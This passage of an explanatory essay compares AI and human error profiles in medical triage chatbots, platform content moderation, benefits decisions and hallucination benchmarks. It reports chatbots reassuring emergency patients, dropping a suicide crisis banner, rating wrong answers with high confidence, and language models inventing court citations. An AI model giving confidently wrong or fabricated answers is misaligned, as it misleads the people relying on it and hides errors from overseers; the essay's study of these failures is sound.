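One of the emergency cases was a 36-year-old who had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. The patient's oxygen was low and carbon dioxide was building up in the blood, a warning that breathing may soon fail. In several answers, the chatbot described the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the researchers' institution,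 notes that the chatbot often identified dangerous findings in its explanation but still reassured the patient.

The test also found an error that few triage nurses would make. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a crisis-line banner to users at high risk of suicide. In one scenario, the patient had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method. The banner appeared in all 16 variants that contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 that also included laboratory values and vital signs.

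### The dispute over the 52%

The 52% error rate comes from 64 emergency answers about only two illnesses, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. In the published reviews of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, one reviewer pointed this out and added that 960 answers do not amount to 960 separate tests if changing the patient's race or gender barely affects the result. At the reviewers' prompting, the researchers added four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. The chatbot got all 128 of those answers right.

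An OpenAI spokesperson objected to the study's method, telling Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, while the study required a verdict after a single message. The company also said that only a limited number of users had access and that it was still improving safety before a wider release. Ramaswamy and colleagues had argued to the reviewers that their tidy, complete descriptions probably made the task easier than real use, where patients leave things out. Both arguments about the method are plausible, so the study could have either understated or overstated how well ChatGPT Health performs in real use.

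*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the format mattered. The researchers gave the original 60 descriptions, without the race, gender and other variations, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original wording and the four answer letters, the models undertriaged the emergency cases in 17% of their answers. When the researchers rewrote the messages in a patient's own style and let the models answer freely, undertriage rose to 50%. When the models received the same rewritten messages but had to choose one letter, it was 21%.

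All the free-text "misses" had been scored as C, but the advice was often more urgent than a C suggests. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not measure them. A clinician who reviewed a sample considered such advice safe, and also disagreed with the study's judgment that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency room at once. Because each format produced new answers, the researchers could not fully separate a change in the advice from a change in its scoring, and they did not test ChatGPT Health itself. The experiment still shows that 52% is a poor estimate of how often chatbots in general miss emergencies.

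Newer models do better on the original emergency cases. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, July 2026) reported that GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94–100% of the emergencies. But they also sent 12–28% of the non-emergency cases to hospital unnecessarily, compared with about 10% for ChatGPT Health. The emergencies were the same 64 messages about asthma and ketoacidosis, so the result is little evidence of how the models would handle other illnesses.

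To find the cause of the original failure, the same researchers asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, asked what the patient should do. All the models were good at the first task. They gave a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency at least 95% of the time, including GPT-5-mini, the small model on which ChatGPT Health reportedly ran.

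Much of the problem therefore seems to be the threshold for sending someone to hospital. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that missing an emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. The threshold doesn't explain everything, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's own probabilities would allow at the same false-alarm rate. The researchers also could not examine the original service, which had changed by then. Still, a poorly chosen threshold is easier to fix than a lack of medical knowledge, provided somebody decides what it should be.

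### The same error with and without a second look

As with the pharmacist's phone calls, a later check raises the right threshold for acting. Suppose missing an emergency is 20 times as bad as a false alarm when nobody looks at the patient again. The patient should go to hospital if the chance of an emergency is above 1/21, or about 5%. Now suppose the patient is in a waiting room where staff catch three quarters of missed emergencies before they do any harm. The average miss is then only five times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold for moving the patient to the front of the queue is 1/6, or about 17%. A patient with a 10% chance of an emergency should therefore go to hospital, but can reasonably wait for a turn after arriving.

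A chatbot with the same error rate as the triage nurses could therefore still be much more dangerous. In their reply to the reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT Health's errors "reach patients directly without a clinician buffer". A patient whose condition is underrated at the hospital still waits in a queue, where a passing nurse or the doctor who eventually sees them may catch the mistake. Someone who reads "see a doctor within 24–48 hours" at home may go to bed with no clinician nearby to notice if they get worse.

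The chatbot's known errors also occur in cases where reassessment matters most. Girish Nadkarni, one of the study's authors, told OPB for *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the chatbot handled textbook emergencies well but misjudged how long patients could wait. Asthma attacks and ketoacidosis can get worse over several hours. Staff in a waiting room may see this and correct the first rating, but at home the patient or a relative has to notice it.

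When people ask a chatbot about their health, other help may be closed or far away. Digital Health Insights reports that about 70% of the health conversations OpenAI counted took place outside normal clinic hours, and that more than 580,000 messages a week came from communities over 30 minutes from a hospital. These users may also benefit most from a chatbot, because their realistic alternative is often no advice at all. An evaluation would miss this benefit if it compared the chatbot only with a nurse, but comparing it only with no advice would overlook patients who would have gone to hospital if the chatbot had not reassured them.

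A chatbot's own confidence is little help in deciding which advice needs checking. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked chatbots to rate their confidence in each answer. Of these ratings, 95.6% were "high", including those for all 23 answers that undertriaged an emergency. A service that sent only low-confidence cases to a human would have sent none of those 23.

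Follow-up questions could supply part of the missing second look, as OpenAI's defence implies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, such as a glucose reading or whether the chest tightness came back. This is sensible and resembles how a nurse reassesses someone in a waiting room. But it leaves the reassessment to the patient, who may have no glucose meter, be confused by the illness, or never send the next message. The researchers consider a test with scripted follow-up answers the most important missing experiment. It would show how well the chatbot uses new information, but measuring how often sick people at home provide it would require a study of real users.

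## Content moderation

Content moderation is the work of finding and acting on posts, accounts and advertisements that break the law or a platform's own rules. The definition in the European Union's Digital Services Act covers this work "whether automated or not", and includes making a post harder to find as well as removing it.

Platforms have always removed many posts that broke no rule (false positives) and left up many that did (false negatives). Someone whose post is removed usually receives a notice and can appeal, unlike the sender of a misfiled email. How well a platform absorbs its wrongful removals therefore depends heavily on how well its appeals work.

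### From detection to audit

In December 2025, a Czech photographer complained that Facebook had removed an artistic nude. The photographer had blurred both nipples, as Facebook's owner, Meta, requires. The case appears in the *Transparency Report* (2026) of Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between social media platforms and users in the EU. The Centre disagreed with the removal and recommended restoring the photo for adults only. Meta did so in March 2026.

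A post can go through six steps on such a path. First, software detects a possible violation or another user reports the post. Software then decides the cases it scores as clear and sends the others to a reviewer, who has traditionally been a person. The platform notifies the user of the decision, ideally naming the rule. If the user appeals, a person or software at the platform reviews the decision. A user who loses the appeal can sometimes go to an outside body, as the photographer did.

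The last step is an audit, which does not depend on complaints. The company draws a sample of its decisions, has reviewers judge them again, and counts the disagreements. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, which implies that about one removal in ten was wrong. Meta also put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Both figures describe the same errors, but the second is a share of the hundreds of billions of items posted that quarter, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million.

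An audit's accuracy depends on the judgments it uses as its standard. Meta also samples content to estimate how much rule-breaking material people see. That estimate rose in several categories in 2025, largely because the company had retrained its reviewers and changed their procedures. Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it was starting to use AI for this measurement too. AI may label the samples more consistently, but Meta will still need people to check the labels, or it could miss mistakes that its moderation and measurement systems both make.

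### Choosing which errors to make

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued in *Governing Online Speech* (2021) that moderation on this scale means choosing which errors to prefer. No platform can judge millions of posts a day without mistakes, so enforcing a rule that sounds absolute, such as "we remove incitement to violence", means deciding how many lawful posts to remove by mistake in order to catch more incitement. Douek wanted platforms to make such choices openly and justify them, weighing the interests on both sides and the probability of error.

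Under the threshold rule from earlier, a platform should act when the chance of a violation, p, is above C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN). Suppose leaving up a certain kind of violation does 4 units of harm and wrongly hiding a post does 1. The platform should then hide the post when p is above 1/5, or 20%. If wrongly deleting the user's whole account does 96 units of harm, the threshold for deletion is 96/100, or 96%, so a score that justifies hiding a post may be far too low to justify deleting the account.

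Appeals against removals reduce the harm from false positives, whereas the later check in triage mostly catches patients whom the nurse rated too low, and so reduces the harm from false negatives. If appeals quickly repair three quarters of the harm from wrongful bans, the average harm falls from 96 to 24, and the threshold for a ban drops to 24/28, or about 86%. A platform with good appeals can therefore ban more readily, but it should become more cautious if its appeals get worse.

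Douek is persuasive about the need to choose between the two kinds of error, but a platform could use that argument as an easy excuse for any particular mistake. A more skilled reviewer can also reduce both kinds at once. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), Douek later argued that regulators rely too much on individual appeals and should pay more attention to how companies design and staff the whole process. The criticism is fair, because an appeal can restore one photo without changing whatever caused its removal.

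### YouTube without its reviewers

In March 2020, the pandemic forced YouTube to send many of its human reviewers home. Until then, software had flagged most suspect videos and people had made many of the final decisions. YouTube now let the software remove more videos without a person checking them. It accepted more wrongful removals, especially under its rules on violent extremism and child safety, rather than limit removals to the clearest cases and leave up more harmful videos.

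YouTube reported removing about 6.1 million videos in the first quarter of 2020 and 11.4 million in the second. Appeals rose from about 166,000 to 325,000 and reinstatements from about 41,000 to 160,000, so the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about a quarter to about half.

Users appealed roughly 3% of removals in both quarters, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose sharply because far more of the appealed removals were wrong. The appeal rate alone would not have revealed this change. The removals that nobody appealed surely included other mistakes, but the appeals data can't show how many.

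YouTube's shift toward automated moderation during lockdown doesn't cleanly compare people with software, though it is often described as a natural experiment. YouTube deliberately made its software stricter at the same time, and people may have uploaded different videos during lockdown. To absorb the errors of this riskier policy, YouTube assigned extra staff to appeals and mostly stopped issuing strikes, the penalties that can add up to the loss of a channel, for videos that no person had reviewed. A creator whose video was wrongly removed therefore usually lost just that video for a while. By September, YouTube was bringing more reviewers back.

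### The right to complain in Europe

YouTube made those arrangements voluntarily, but the Digital Services Act has since made some of them compulsory for online platforms in the EU. A platform must give users reasons when it restricts their content or account, and must tell them whether it used automation. Users then have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. People who reported a post that the platform decided to leave up can also complain on the same terms.

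Article 20, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires a platform to reverse a wrong decision "without undue delay" and to tell the complainant about other ways to seek redress. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which the platform may not make "solely on the basis of automated means". A reviewer who reads every complaint clearly satisfies this requirement, but it is unclear whether an employee who oversees software deciding thousands of complaints does. In January 2026, a parliamentary question published in the European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) asked the European Commission how it enforces the ban on fully automated decisions.

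Users who are still unhappy can go to a certified dispute settlement body. Article 21 requires the body to be independent and the platform to engage with it in good faith. The body's decision does not bind the platform.

Platforms reverse a large share of the decisions that users challenge. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of 165 million appealed decisions. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* found a higher rate in the largest platforms' combined reports for the second half of 2025.

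| Who reviewed the decision | Period | Cases | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms themselves (European Commission) | First two years of the Act | 165 million | 30% |
| Platforms themselves (Maynard) | July–December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39.1%, including partial reversals |
| Outside bodies (European Commission) | January–June 2025 | More than 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |
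| Outside bodies (Maynard) | July–December 2025 | 7,770 | 85.5% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, content reviewed | April 2025–March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |

None of these percentages is an error rate for moderation as a whole. People are more likely to appeal when they think the platform is wrong, so the error rate among appealed decisions should be higher than the one in ten that Meta found in its own audit. A reversal rate also depends on both the accuracy of the first decision and the quality of the review. YouTube reversed its decision on 9.6% of complaints in the second half of 2025, while TikTok did so on 46.2%. YouTube's first decisions may have been more accurate, or its reviewers may have been less willing to change them.

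Default decisions explain the 85.5%. When a platform does not send the disputed content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe can decide for the user by default, as it did in 7,378 of its 10,285 decisions. With these defaults included, its rate of decisions against platforms would be 88%. If platforms also count them in their own reports, most of the apparent failures are cases that no outsider examined.

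Default decisions are most common in disputes over suspended accounts. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 14,000 requests about suspensions, of which more than 5,000 fell within its remit. Platforms supplied the content it needed in fewer than 150 of those cases. The Centre overturned 35% of the suspensions it could review, a lower rate than for removed posts, though the sample is small and may not be typical. The other users got at most a default decision in their favour, which the platform could ignore.

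Outside review is also slow and little used. The Centre took 65 days on average, and Maynard counted only one out-of-court dispute for roughly every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. Outside review can still reveal patterns that don't show up in single appeals. The Slovak group digiQ brought the Centre hate speech that platforms had left up, and the Centre disagreed with the platforms in 84% of the cases it examined. Most of the posts were in Slovak, and either the platforms' filters had missed them or nobody had assessed them. Better software could plausibly help with such posts.

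### Meta's move to language models

For years, Meta had moderated content with automated systems alongside human reviewers, who often worked for contractors such as Accenture. In March 2026, it announced that it would rely less on contractors and deploy more advanced AI wherever the AI consistently outperformed its existing methods (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools were built on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots.

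In one early test, the AI caught twice as much sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams and cut the error rate by more than 60%. As with the triage nurses, improvement on both counts suggests better judgment, not just a different threshold. The new systems also work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the older ones covered about 80 languages.

By June, language models had taken over about half of the review requests that Meta used to send to people. The company aimed to automate at least 90% of reviews for some kinds of violation by the end of the year. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) cites both figures from the *Financial Times*. Meta told the newspaper that the models catch 10% more violations than human reviewers, with 13% fewer errors. Some employees warned that the company was moving too quickly, with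 too little oversight. A Chinese summary of the same story, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员* (2026), adds that the change could save Meta billions of dollars a year, and that people had usually handled users' appeals.

It is less clear who handles appeals now. In March, Meta promised that people would "continue to play a key role" in its most critical decisions, and gave appeals against disabled accounts as an example. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the same announcement as giving AI more power over appeals, and reports that Meta later laid off thousands of staff, including people who handled appeals. Both descriptions can be true, since people could play a key role by setting policy and checking samples while software answers most appeals.

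### When the error is a lost account

Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta told her it had marked the accounts for deletion because of fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected her appeal in an automated reply that read, "You cannot request another review of this decision" (quoted by Constantin, drawing on a *New York Times* investigation).

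The Digital Services Act applies in Portugal, so Meta had to tell the Hansons about out-of-court dispute settlement. It may have done so elsewhere in the message, but the quoted sentence would discourage most people from looking. Even if the couple had found an outside body, Meta would probably not have sent it the content, judging by the record of Appeals Centre Europe.

Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only after the *Times* intervened. In another case, Meta restored an influencer's account, banned it again within days and then restored it a second time. Restoring the account evidently did not remove the cause of the ban, much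 as the hospital pharmacist corrected the methotrexate order but not the list it came from.

More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. The petition shows widespread anger, but not how many bans were wrong, since people Meta banned correctly can sign too. The company's automated support had also failed in May, when hackers used its customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts.

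Moderation systems can wrongly ban thousands of users even without a language model. On 7 July, Washenko (2026) reported in *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May* that the bug may have wrongly banned about 8,200 accounts on the chat platform. The bans began in May, so the errors had gone on for at least five weeks. Users notice when they lose an account, but each user sees only one ban. To discover a bug, the company has to notice that many complaints have the same cause.

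The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation independently, has started to examine account bans as well as posts. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* calls this the Board's first review of how the company disables accounts. In June 2026 the Board found that a ban raised "serious questions" and "due process concerns", according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). Due process here means giving people a fair chance to know and answer the case against them. In October, the Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced research to develop industry-wide guidance on moderating with language models.

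### Errors during an election

On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a national protest coalition, during a day of action to encourage early voting. The account disappeared at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, at the height of the events. It was down for about 90 minutes, and its administrators could not log in for several hours.

The correction was quick compared with the Hansons' case, but the organisers needed the account that afternoon, and restoring it in the evening could not recover the audience they had lost. By contrast, restoring a holiday photo after 90 minutes would have undone nearly all of the harm.

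A Meta spokesman first attributed the takedown to unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said that network security systems had detected a tool using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to read profiles and posts in intense bursts, and that automated protections had wrongly taken the account down. If so, a security system had misclassified a pattern of activity, rather than a language model misjudging a political message. An administrator would find such an error hard to rebut without knowing what the system had detected.

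During Brazil's presidential election, the campaign of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva asked the Superior Electoral Court on 10 October to act against Meta, accusing it of favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. According to Wallace, the campaign alleged that Meta had restricted sharing of some of Lula's posts. It also complained that automatic translation had changed "future prisoner" to "future president" in comments about Bolsonaro. Meta blamed technical errors and denied treating the candidates unequally.

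The mistranslation would be hard to correct through appeals. Meta had not removed the comment or penalised its writer, so nobody received a notice. A reader who relied on the translation had no reason to doubt it. Appeals work when people recognise that a decision has gone against them, but platform automation also makes other kinds of error.

The court ordered Meta on 15 October to treat both candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Four days later, the court found Meta's answer insufficient and gave the company 24 hours to prove it had not restricted either candidate. Meta then listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts.

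Bolsonaro's campaign later also complained of unfair treatment, which makes deliberate favouritism less likely but doesn't rule out errors that hurt one side more. Electoral prosecutors argued that the errors varied by candidate and that Meta had not fully complied. Lula won the runoff on 25 October, and in early November the court had not yet decided on a fine.

Meta's two-hour promise shows that it can arrange fast human review when a court demands it. The promise covered the advertising accounts of two presidential campaigns, a tiny number of cases with an obvious deadline, but not the accounts of the campaigns' supporters or ordinary Brazilian users. Meta could not necessarily review everyone's cases as quickly.

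### Fewer errors and worse correction

Meta's main defence is that AI makes fewer mistakes than people. This may well be true, but the AI's mistakes could still be harder to absorb, because a hidden comment and a deleted business account count equally in an average error rate.

A percentage fall in total moderation errors does not show whether harm has fallen, because some errors are worse than others. Suppose, in an invented example, that human reviewers wrongly hide 900 posts and wrongly delete 100 accounts, and that losing an account is 100 times as bad as having a post hidden. The harm is 900 + 100 × 100 = 10,900 units. An AI system then makes 13% fewer errors, or 870. If 102 of those are deleted accounts and 768 are hidden posts, the harm rises to 768 + 102 × 100 = 10,968 units, because the two extra deletions outweigh the 132 fewer hidden posts. A real system might instead reduce wrongful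 deletions by more than 13%.

Worse appeals can outweigh a drop in errors, even if every type of error falls equally. If a more accurate system makes 13% fewer wrongful account deletions, 100 become 87. If human appeals used to restore 80 of the 100, 20 people lost their accounts permanently. If automated appeals restore only half of the 87, about 43 people lose theirs, more than twice as many as before.

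Averages over time can mislead too. Meta reported that its mistake rate stayed consistent in the last quarter of 2025, except for "a very brief period" when a bug more than doubled false positives. Such a burst may barely change a three-month average, but it still matters to anyone who needed an account on those days, as No Kings did on 17 October.

A Meta spokesman told the *Times* that older tools, not the new AI, had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. The company blamed a security system for the No Kings suspension and technical errors for the problems in Brazil. These cases therefore do not show that Meta's language models ban people wrongly more often than human reviewers did, and returning to the old process might not have helped the Hansons.

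However, the reply does not cover what happened after the bans. Rodney's long struggle to recover her accounts would have been the same whether an old classifier or a new model had disabled them. If the older tools wrongly banned many people, Meta also needed a better appeal process before it reduced the staff who could provide one. Its March announcement did promise better ways to appeal mistakes, and a support assistant that helps users see why their content was removed and track an appeal. This could help people who have been unable to find the right form, as long as someone reviewing the appeal can recognise and reverse a mistake.

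To judge whether the change has helped, an outsider would need separate counts of wrongful account bans and wrongful post removals, the share of these errors that appeals correct, and how long users wait. Wallace notes that an October report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found that platforms have disclosed little about how their automated systems work or how they test them.

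Meta could also make wrongful bans less damaging, without knowing any of those numbers, by hiding suspected accounts and deleting nothing until a person has reviewed the appeal. Hiding an account stops most of the harm it could do to others, and keeping its data costs little. A mistaken ban would still interrupt a business like the Hansons' but would not destroy it.

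## How to tell whether an AI error is the same kind as the old one

Meta compared its language models with its human reviewers by counting errors. A count leaves out most of what an institution needs to know before it relies on its existing corrections to handle an AI system's errors. An error profile is the full description of a system's errors: how often they happen, on which cases, how severe, visible and reversible they are, and whether they depend on one another. The proposal's second premise, that an AI system's errors are of a kind the institution already absorbs, is a claim about the whole profile.

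In a 2025 essay for the Systemic Risk Centre, Michael Hsu, who was acting head of the agency that supervises America's national banks until February 2025, warns against settling that claim by resemblance. Hsu calls it a category error to treat AI as "close enough" to something familiar and manage it under the existing rules. Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors and regulators treated everything rated AAA as low risk, from ordinary company bonds to complex securities built from other packages of debt. The shared rating hid the difference until the losses came. Hsu also thinks that banks can be too slow to adopt AI, so the remedy is to examine the properties that matter when something goes wrong rather than to avoid AI.

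### Seven questions

Seven questions cover the properties that decide whether an institution can absorb an error as it absorbed the old one.

1. Does the error fall on the same cases? A pharmacist double-checks the drugs that people often confuse, and may pass a wrong dose of a drug that nobody used to get wrong.
2. Is the worst outcome the same? A new system may make the usual small mistakes and, once in a while, one far worse than any the old process made.
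3. Is the error as visible? People who lose an account complain, but someone who reads a mistranslated comment has no reason to.
4. Is it as reversible? The time available counts too, since No Kings got its Instagram account back after the afternoon it was needed.
5. Is it as independent of other errors? Ten tired nurses make ten separate mistakes, whereas one faulty model in ten hospitals can make the same mistake in all of them.
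6. Is it as exposed to manipulation? Someone who learns what fools a system can provoke the error on purpose.
7. Is someone answerable for it? A person or company has to explain the error, pay for it and change the process.

A difference between an AI system's errors and the old ones matters only if it makes the errors harder to absorb. If the system's mistakes are milder or easier to spot than a clerk's, the difference is an improvement. Even errors that are harder to absorb in one respect don't rule out a deployment, as long as somebody replaces the safeguard that the old process provided. For instance, if errors have become harder to see, the institution can audit a random sample of decisions. Some safeguards are harder to replace, because no later check helps when the harm is immediate and permanent.

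### Two systems that are wrong 2% of the time

Imagine a benefits office that decides 10,000 applications a month. Its clerks get 2% of them wrong, and an AI system that could replace the clerks has the same error rate. All the errors are underpayments of about the same size.

The clerks' mistakes are mostly typing slips, spread across every kind of applicant. The decision letter gives one amount and the bank statement another, so most people notice, complain and get the right payment. The AI system's mistakes are all among the 400 applicants with two employers, because it sometimes counts one of their wages twice. The letter and the payment show the same wrong amount, so few people notice.

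| | Clerks | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions per 10,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Applicants who notice and get the right payment | 180 | 20 |
| Applicants who stay underpaid | 20 | 180 |
| Error rate among applicants with two employers | about 2% | 50% |

The two systems are equally accurate, but the AI system leaves nine times as many people short of money. Its errors fall on different cases, are less visible and share a single cause. One advantage of a shared cause is that once somebody discovers the double counting, a programmer can correct it and the office can search its records for everyone affected, which is impossible with scattered typing slips. But someone has to read the errors as well as count them to discover it, as Sahami and colleagues did with their three misfiled emails.

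### Errors made with full confidence

Schneier and Sanders described two ways language models' mistakes differed from people's in early 2025. People's mistakes cluster at the edges of what they know. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. The models' mistakes seemed scattered across all subjects, and the models gave wrong answers as confidently as right ones. If this is still true, a supervisor can't rely on catching errors by concentrating on a model's weak subjects or waiting for it to express doubt.

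The point about confidence now fits some models much better than others. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test by an independent benchmarking firm, asks factual questions and lets a model decline to answer. The firm defines a model's hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate therefore leaves out questions the model answered correctly and measures how often it gives a wrong answer when it should have declined to answer. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a rate of roughly 70%, inferred from its other scores.

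The most accurate model can also make more hidden mistakes than a less accurate one. Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, the most of any model. Its net score, which in effect subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, was 46, so it answered about 22% wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54, which, together with its hallucination rate, implies that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. An institution that can pass unanswered questions to a person might reasonably prefer Carbon, even though it answers fewer questions correctly.

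Models have improved since Schneier and Sanders wrote. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even the best models were right only slightly more often than they were wrong. The later scores are much higher, even though the firm had removed questions that had become too easy. But the test covers factual recall, and a model that declines an obscure question may still be overconfident when judging a case, as the chatbots in the psychiatric triage study were.

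A hallucination rate also means little without its definition. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for its Astra model and found that the reported rate changed from 4.2% to 2% during the same afternoon. The rate for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4%. A hospital or law firm comparing products needs to know how the developer or tester calculated each figure.

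The claim that AI errors don't cluster looks weaker. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) found that models were less accurate on the questions they spent longest reasoning about. Their mistakes therefore cluster on questions that are hard for them, although a person might not find the same questions hard. Schneier and Sanders also noticed some human-like faults, such as answers that change with the wording of a question and poorer memory for the middle of a long document.

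### Bias and variance

The main question for Hägele and colleagues was whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time. They put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right dose of a drug is 10 mg. One system always answers 13, so its bias is 3, its variance is 0 and its mean squared error is 9. Another answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half. Its average is right, so its bias is 0, but every answer is 3 mg from that average, so its variance and mean squared error are both 9.

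The researchers used versions of this formula suited to multiple-choice questions and computer code. They tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and measured what share of the error came from variance. The share grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Task difficulty explains only part of this increase. When they divided the answers to the same question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer answers were about as accurate, but their errors were less consistent.

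In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and more scattered on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. Hägele and colleagues expect that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will often look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

That would be fairly good news for the proposal, because factories and hospitals have long experience with accidents. But the experiments used tasks with clear right answers. The researchers worry that if developers train a model towards a badly chosen goal, bias could dominate as the model becomes more capable. This concern is especially relevant to institutions whose real aims are hard to write down, such as courts and welfare offices.

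### When a second opinion helps

Asking again works against variance. If a system gives E independent answers and someone averages them, the error becomes

bias² + variance / E.

Averaging nine answers cuts the scattered dosing system's error from 9 to 1. The system that always answers 13 still has an error of 9, because the average of nine 13s is 13. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the pattern by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in a difficult science test. As they averaged larger groups of answers, up to 32 at a time, variance fell in line with the formula and bias did not change.

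Majority voting has a similar effect, but it can also increase errors. Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question three times, independently. If each answer has an 80% chance of being right, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 35% of the time, because voting reinforces whichever answer the system is more likely to give.

Catching a consistent error requires a second opinion from a source that doesn't make the same error, and two similar AI models may well both make it. Hsu lists running an alternative model in parallel among the practices of leading institutions. A person can also give the second opinion, as the oncology pharmacist did with the methotrexate order.

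Consistent errors are easier to find in testing. ChatGPT Health left out the crisis banner in every test that included laboratory values, so any one of those tests revealed the fault. An inconsistent error can be absent from a single test, so a tester who runs each case once may approve a system that fails a third of the time.

Repeated answers also have to be averaged before anyone acts on them. A hospital can average nine dose recommendations from a model, but not the results of giving a patient the drug nine times. Hägele and colleagues make the same point about AI systems that act in the world, where people usually can't reset the situation and try again.

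### Mistakes that cross a dangerous line

Mistaking one harmless kind of mole for another does a patient little damage, but calling a melanoma harmless may be fatal. An accuracy score counts these errors equally. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, separate them by calling an error "human-like" if the wrong answer belongs to the same broad group as the right one, and "non-human" if it belongs to a different one.

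In the first test, an image classifier labeled 18,500 photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds. It got 4,280 wrong, and in 1,843 of those it mistook a cat for a dog or a dog for a cat. Few people would make that mistake, and the classifier's 77% accuracy doesn't show how often it happened.

For skin images, the dangerous errors are those that mistake benign for malignant or the reverse. The researchers added one model to predict when the classifier was wrong and another to predict whether the error was dangerous. If the first predicted an error and the second predicted that it was dangerous, the software switched to the most likely diagnosis in the other category. On 1,512 test images, this reduced dangerous errors by 34.1%, from roughly 15% of images to just under 10%. On images of prostate tissue, the reduction was 12.6%. The correction needed only the probabilities that the classifier had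 already produced.

The skin data don't fully support the label "non-human". Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates acknowledge that people make some of these errors too, and they defined the category by severity, without comparing the software with dermatologists. Their results are useful evidence about the worst outcome, but weak evidence that the software errs on different patients than dermatologists do.

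Earlier face-recognition research offers better evidence on that point. People made mistakes mainly when the lighting was poor or the angle awkward, whereas software was more likely to mistake two different people for the same person. An airport that sent only the badly lit photographs to an officer could miss many of the software's mistakes.

### Invented citations in court

Courts are used to bad citations. A lawyer may give the wrong page, rely on an overturned decision or exaggerate what a judge held. The opposing lawyer and the judge can look up the case, and the lawyer who signed the filing is responsible for any errors. Language models have also cited cases that never existed.

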